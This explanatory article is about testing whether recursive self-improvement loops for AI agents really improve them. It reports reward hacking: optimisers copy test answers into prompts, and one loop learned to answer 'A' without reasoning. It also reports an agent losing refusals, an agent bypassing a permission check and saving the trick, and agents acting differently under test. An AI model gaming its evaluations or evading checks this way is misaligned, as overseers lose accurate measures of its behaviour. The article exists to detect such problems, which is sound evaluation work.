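The proposer needs cases to study in detail, the gate needs separate cases for comparing versions, and the final test needs a third set that neither has used. Someone with 1,000 past customer requests might keep 400 for proposing changes, 300 for selecting versions and 300 for the final test. Near-identical requests should go into the same set, or the final test will partly repeat cases the loop has already used.

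A team can easily spoil the third set by testing many versions on it and reporting the best. The set also gradually becomes another selection set if the team tests one version, dislikes the result, adjusts the loop and tests again. A careful team decides beforehand which version to test, and collects new cases if it needs another attempt.

In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) checked the evidence in 90 papers on recursive self-improvement and collected examples of gains that shrank on new tasks. The Mendel Gödel Machine's agent gained 42.4 points on the 60 coding tasks that guided its search. It gained 10.0 and 13.3 points on two new coding benchmarks, a smaller but more convincing improvement. The agent from the rival Huxley-Gödel Machine lost 3.4 points on one of these benchmarks.

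### Copied answers and swollen prompts

A proposer that sees the questions and correct answers can simply write the answers into the agent's instructions. *HarnessEvolve* (Jiang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop at Huawei that checks for this before it tests a change. An AI judge rates each edited file from 0 to 1 for how far it contains training questions the agent got wrong and their answers. A quality gate rejects the edit if any file scores above 0.8, or if the edit adds more than five worked examples to a file, since these can lengthen the prompt without teaching the agent anything general. The optimiser receives the reason for a rejection and may revise the edit up to three times.

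An edit that passes then goes through a performance gate. The new version must do at least as well as the current one on the latest batch of 40 training cases, and it may lose at most 2.5 percentage points (one case) on either of the two previous batches. After each pass through the training data, the system scores the accepted versions on a validation set and keeps the best. The researchers use the test set only at the end.

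On questions about telecoms networks, test accuracy rose from 43.4% to 86.9% with the full system and to 80.1% without the quality gate. The gate therefore seems to improve test accuracy as well as prevent misleading training scores. When the optimiser can't copy answers, it has to find changes that also work on new questions. But the comparison gives only one figure per variant, with no estimate of the spread. Jiang and colleagues also don't report the ungated version's training score, which would show how much copying inflated it.

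### Fair comparisons

The starting agent is the obvious baseline, but it may be broken, like the paper reviewer in *Hyperagents* that scored zero because of the format of its answers. It is best to fix such faults before measuring the gain. A second baseline is an agent that a competent person has spent a day improving by hand.

The third comparison uses the same budget without the loop. If the loop used 30 million tokens to produce 50 versions, the starting agent should get 30 million tokens to write independent versions, and the winner should be chosen using the same selection cases. In Smith's work on DNA motifs, the best independent attempt did as well on the full benchmark as the best program from the loop.

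In their audit, Chen and colleagues separate three meanings of "the same budget". The cost of running the finished agent matters when judging whether it is a better product, since an agent that makes five attempts at every task may win just by spending more. The cost of the search matters when comparing the loop with other methods. The total cost, which includes failed candidates, AI judges and people's time, determines whether the loop was worth running. Giving two methods the same number of proposals doesn't equalise any of these costs.

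Another useful control is a loop that can't learn, for example because it receives shuffled feedback. Suppose 99 proposals are all exactly as good as the starting agent, and the errors in their scores are independent. A gate that accepts any proposal scoring above the current agent's score will still accept about four of them, so a list of accepted changes is not evidence of progress.

Scoring the finished agent again shows how much of its result was luck. In the Athanor project, a winning candidate's first score was higher than the average of its later scores in 19 of 23 cases. Rerunning the whole loop from the start shows whether the method usually works, which retesting one finished agent cannot show.

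A claim that the system has become better at *making* improvements needs a different comparison. If one agent scores zero because of a formatting error and another because it lacks a difficult skill, any improver will look much better when it starts from the first. The old and new improvers must therefore start from the same agent, with the same budget. In such a test of the MetaRSI system, the updated improver added 7.2 points and the original added 4.9. A similar test of AIDE² compared an improver that the system had discovered with one that people had designed. The discovered improver ended at 0.780 and the human-designed one at 0.782, and the researchers called the result inconclusive.

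### A second measure of the goal

New cases can't reveal an AI judge's mistakes if the same judge marks them. Chen and colleagues express the problem as

expected measured gain − true gain = λ × increase in the judge's bias

where λ is the extent to which the second evaluator shares the bias of the first. It is 1 for the same judge used in the same way and 0 for an evaluator with unrelated errors. If the search has made the judge overrate the agent by 8 points more than before, a second judge with λ = 0.5 will overstate the gain by 4 points. A judge from another company may not be different enough, as Zhou found when three model families accepted many of the same wrong answers. A safer second measure is of another kind, such as grades from experienced staff or a count of customers who write again about the same problem.

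In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues at Amazon (2026) used two scores in a loop that trained a 30-billion-parameter language model for a public competition in reasoning puzzles. They ran eight agents in each of four rounds. Seven tried different changes to the training data or settings, while one left the recipe unchanged to show how much results varied by chance. The table gives both scores, the internal development score and the public leaderboard score.

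| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The internal and leaderboard scores rose together until the third round, when the agents concentrated on equations, where the model looked weakest. They raised its internal score on equations from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. Overall internal scores reached a record 0.93 to 0.94, but leaderboard scores stayed between 0.84 and 0.85.

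The system could notice this because one agent fetched the leaderboard after every round and compared its scores with the internal ones. A meta agent read that comparison before writing the next round's instructions. In a test in the other direction, the agents gave equations less weight in training, and the internal score for equations fell but the leaderboard score did not. Equations were evidently not what was limiting the model's leaderboard score.

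The meta agent then stopped asking for higher internal scores and instead asked for changes that might lower them but help on the leaderboard, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data and using a reweighted score to choose among saved copies of the model. The final model scored 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry, and ranked eighth of about 4,000.

Shi and colleagues call this a discovery by the loop. The meta agent did change its search policy without help, but people had made the change much easier by writing permanent instructions to treat the leaderboard as authoritative and to use the gap between the two scores to judge how far to trust the internal one. By the end, the leaderboard was also part of the loop and no longer an independent test. The last gain of 0.01 comes from a single campaign and could partly reflect luck in choosing among candidates.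 Checking it would require puzzles that the system had never received scores for.

### Properties that the score omits

A version can pass all these tests and still be worse in some way that nobody scored. For example, the coding agent in the study by Shao and colleagues stopped refusing many requests it had previously refused, while it was learning ordinary programming lessons. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety needs its own measurements across successive updates, because a harmful change can persist. If a coding agent gets round a permission check once, the damage may end there, but if it saves the trick as a reusable skill, later versions can inherit it.

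For a customer-service agent, the company could run a fixed set of checks after each accepted change, covering, for example, false statements about company policy, requests the agent should refuse, money refunded and the cost per request. Fixed software checks like Wahi's can handle some of these. Checking after every change shows which one caused a decline, so the company can undo it. Because an agent may behave differently when it can recognise a test, some of the figures should come from ordinary use.

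Token use can also help to show whether an agent has learned anything, because an agent that has learned should need fewer tokens even if its success rate is already too high to rise much. In *SEA-Eval*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave five agents with lasting memories the same simple task three times, followed by two variations of it. The table shows average token use, in thousands, and the success rate.

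| Agent | First attempt | Third attempt | Second variation | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenericAgent | 199 | 64 | 140 | 95.0% |
| OpenClaw | 1,905 | 1,119 | 898 | 96.7% |
| Claude Code | 252 | 100 | 105 | 91.7% |
| Codex | 129 | 115 | 158 | 85.0% |
| Hermes | 356 | 227 | 299 | 65.0% |

GenericAgent and OpenClaw succeeded about equally often, but on one task OpenClaw used 31.2 times as many tokens. The researchers describe OpenClaw as showing "pseudo-evolution", meaning that it keeps completing tasks without becoming more efficient.

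The table doesn't quite support that, since OpenClaw's average use fell by 41% between the first and third attempts. Its median change per task was close to zero, though, so large savings on a few tasks probably explain the fall in the average. Tests that put unrelated tasks in between give stronger evidence. When the agents then attempted a variation of the original task, the median change was a 22% increase for OpenClaw and a 29% decrease for GenericAgent.

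Some of GenericAgent's learning was also specific to the exact task. It used 68% fewer tokens on the third attempt but only 30% fewer on the second variation. Codex, which ran on a different underlying model, used few tokens from the start and so had little room to improve. An agent can also reduce its token count by skipping a necessary check, so a lower count is a gain only if the quality of the work holds up.

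### When to stop the loop

Extra rounds cost money and give the loop more chances to exploit its evaluator. In ECG-RSI, one of the systems in the audit, the error rate on the feedback cases fell from 39.6% to 21.3% over three rounds. But the gains on seven outside benchmarks shrank from 13.1 points in the first round to 3.0 in the second and 0.4 in the third, when performance on three of them got worse.

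The simplest stopping rule is to stop after a fixed number of tries without improvement. HarnessEvolve ends a pass through the data after ten consecutive rejections by its performance gate, and ends the whole run after five passes without a better validation score. It runs at most 20 passes.

*When Is Enough Enough in Self-Evolving LLM Systems?* (Yin, Liu and Qi, 2026) proposes a stopping rule that uses evidence from rejected versions as well as accepted ones. The best score stays flat whether proposals fail badly or narrowly, so it is little help in deciding whether to continue. The rule instead compares each proposal with the current version on every validation case, scoring 1 if the proposal corrects a wrong answer, −1 if it spoils a right one and 0 otherwise. The user chooses the smallest average gain per round that justifies continuing, which is 1 percentage point in the main experiments.

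The rule then works like a bet that worthwhile improvement has ended. It starts with a stake of 1 and, for each case, multiplies the stake by

1 + λ(ε − X)

where λ is the size of the bet, at most ½. With the largest bet, a corrected answer multiplies the stake by 0.505, a spoiled one by 1.505 and an unchanged one by 1.005. If a proposal changes nothing on 200 cases, the stake grows 2.7-fold. The loop stops when the stake reaches 20, which takes just over three such rounds.

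The rule also starts a new bet every round, so early successes don't delay the alarm for long. When a bet reaches 20, the system uses the round in which that bet started as its estimate of when worthwhile improvement ended, and returns the version from just before that round. The table shows results for a loop that rewrites an agent's written skills, with DeepSeek V4 Flash as the model.

| | SearchQA | GSM8K | OfficeQA |
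|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at round | 4 of 40 | 4 of 40 | 8 of 16 |
| Tokens saved | 91.6% | 89.8% | 48.4% |
| Test accuracy at the start | 77.2% | 84.0% | 14.5% |
| After the full run | 82.0% | 98.2% | 33.7% |
| With the stopping rule | 82.4% | 97.4% | 32.6% |
| Difference in points (95% interval) | +0.43 (−1.10 to 1.96) | −0.80 (−1.91 to 0.31) | −1.16 (−8.72 to 6.39) |

None of the differences is statistically significant, but on OfficeQA the interval is wide enough to include a loss of almost nine points. On GSM8K, the score fell by between 0.8 and 1.6 points with each of the three models tested in this loop, which may be a small but real loss. With DeepSeek, the drop meant 13 wrong answers out of 500 instead of nine, which many users would accept for a tenth of the price.

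The size of the saving depends on the original budget. If a task stops improving after one or two rounds, almost any sensible stopping rule will save most of a 40-round budget. The main results compare the new rule with the full run, so they don't show how much it improves on a simple waiting rule like the one in HarnessEvolve.

Yin and colleagues prove that, with the threshold of 20, the average time to a false alarm is at least 20 rounds if worthwhile improvement continues. This is a weaker guarantee than a 5% limit on the risk of stopping too early, and false alarms could still be common in a 40-round run. The rule did not signal a stop during 16 rounds on a spreadsheet benchmark where validation accuracy rose from 37.5% to 70%.

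On the mathematics benchmark LiveMath, the rule stopped the loop at round 8 and returned the version from round 1. The full run later accepted an instruction to answer "A" without reasoning, which raised the score because "A" was so often the right answer. Stopping early avoided this exploit, but the rule can't detect exploits. If the same instruction had appeared in round 2, the rule would have counted it as a large improvement.

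### The evidence behind published claims

To see how often researchers make these checks, Chen and colleagues searched for preprints that mention recursive self-improvement. They found 114 that ran a loop and claimed a gain. The table covers the 90 of these that described their own system as recursively self-improving.

| Evidence reported | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Some evaluation beyond the development tasks | 90% |
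| Evaluation on tasks with no role in selection | 60% |
| Comparison with a matched budget | 37% |
| At least two full runs, each with a separate evaluation | 22% |
| Control without useful feedback | 19% |
| Internal and outside scores for the same rounds | 11% |

Of the 26 papers that claimed a better improver, 23 made some relevant comparison. Only four tested an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with the same budget.

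The true figures may be somewhat worse, because an AI assistant classified most of the papers and tended to overrate how well they kept their tests separate from selection. People also classified a random sample, which included 22 papers on self-described recursive systems. Of these, 45% used tasks that played no role in selection and 14% evaluated at least two full runs, though percentages from so few papers are rough.

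A missing check doesn't make a gain false, and the audit may overlook some good evidence. It excludes the transfer test in *Hyperagents* because the task agent moved along with the meta agent. But Zhang and colleagues also transferred only the meta agent and paired it with a fresh task agent, and that test appears to meet the audit's standard.

### A worked decision

Suppose a company's self-improvement loop has tried 60 versions of a customer-service agent, and a manager must decide whether to adopt the one that scored highest. All the numbers in this example are invented.

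| Measure | Starting agent | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Signal: AI judge's pass rate on 200 selection cases | 70% | 82% |
| Held-out score: the same judge on 400 new cases | 70% | 71% |
| Second measure: customers who don't write again about the same problem within a week (1,000 per version) | 80% | 75% |

The held-out score shows that the 12-point gain does not generalise. If the two agents differed on 76 of the 400 new cases, the 95% interval for the difference would run from about −3 to +5 points. Luck explains part of the gap, since the luckiest of 60 equally good versions would appear to gain about 7.5 points on average, or less if the versions tend to pass the same cases. The winner may also have adapted to the selection cases.

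To find out, the manager should run the winner on those cases again. If its score falls back towards 70%, the first result was luck. If it stays near 82%, the agent suits those particular cases, and someone should check the changes for copied answers.

The fall in the second measure is unlikely to be chance, because its interval of about −9 to −1 points excludes zero. The new agent most likely gives worse help in a way the judge can't detect. The flat held-out score doesn't rule this out, because it comes from the same judge. Experienced staff should compare 100 pairs of answers without knowing which agent wrote them. If they prefer the old agent's answers, the judge needs correcting before the loop runs again.

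If the staff see no difference, the second measure may be misleading. For example, the new agent might end each reply by inviting customers to write back. The manager should read a sample of the repeat messages and confirm that the company assigned customers to the two agents at random.

Meanwhile, the manager should reject the winner and keep the starting agent in service. More rounds with the same judge would probably make things worse. If the company uses the 400 held-out cases to repair the judge or the loop, it will need new cases to test the next candidate.

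Other results would call for different next steps.

| Signal | Held-out score, same judge | Second measure | Most likely explanation | What to run next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Up | Up | A real gain | The whole loop again, and independent attempts with the same budget |
| Up | Flat | Flat | Luck, or changes that fit only the selection cases | The winner again on the selection cases, and a loop with shuffled feedback |
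| Up | Up | Flat or down | The judge rewards something that doesn't help customers | A blind comparison by staff |
| Flat | Flat | Flat | Poor proposals, or a signal that can't separate versions | A clearly better version written by hand |

The last row reflects a distinction in Akhbari (2026), *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems*, between a system that proposes too few good ideas and an evaluator whose scores don't match true quality. Akhbari recommends changing one component at a time to tell such causes apart. The manager can keep the evaluator fixed and have it score the handwritten version. If the score rises, the loop needs a better proposer, but if it doesn't, a better proposer won't help until the company fixes the signal.
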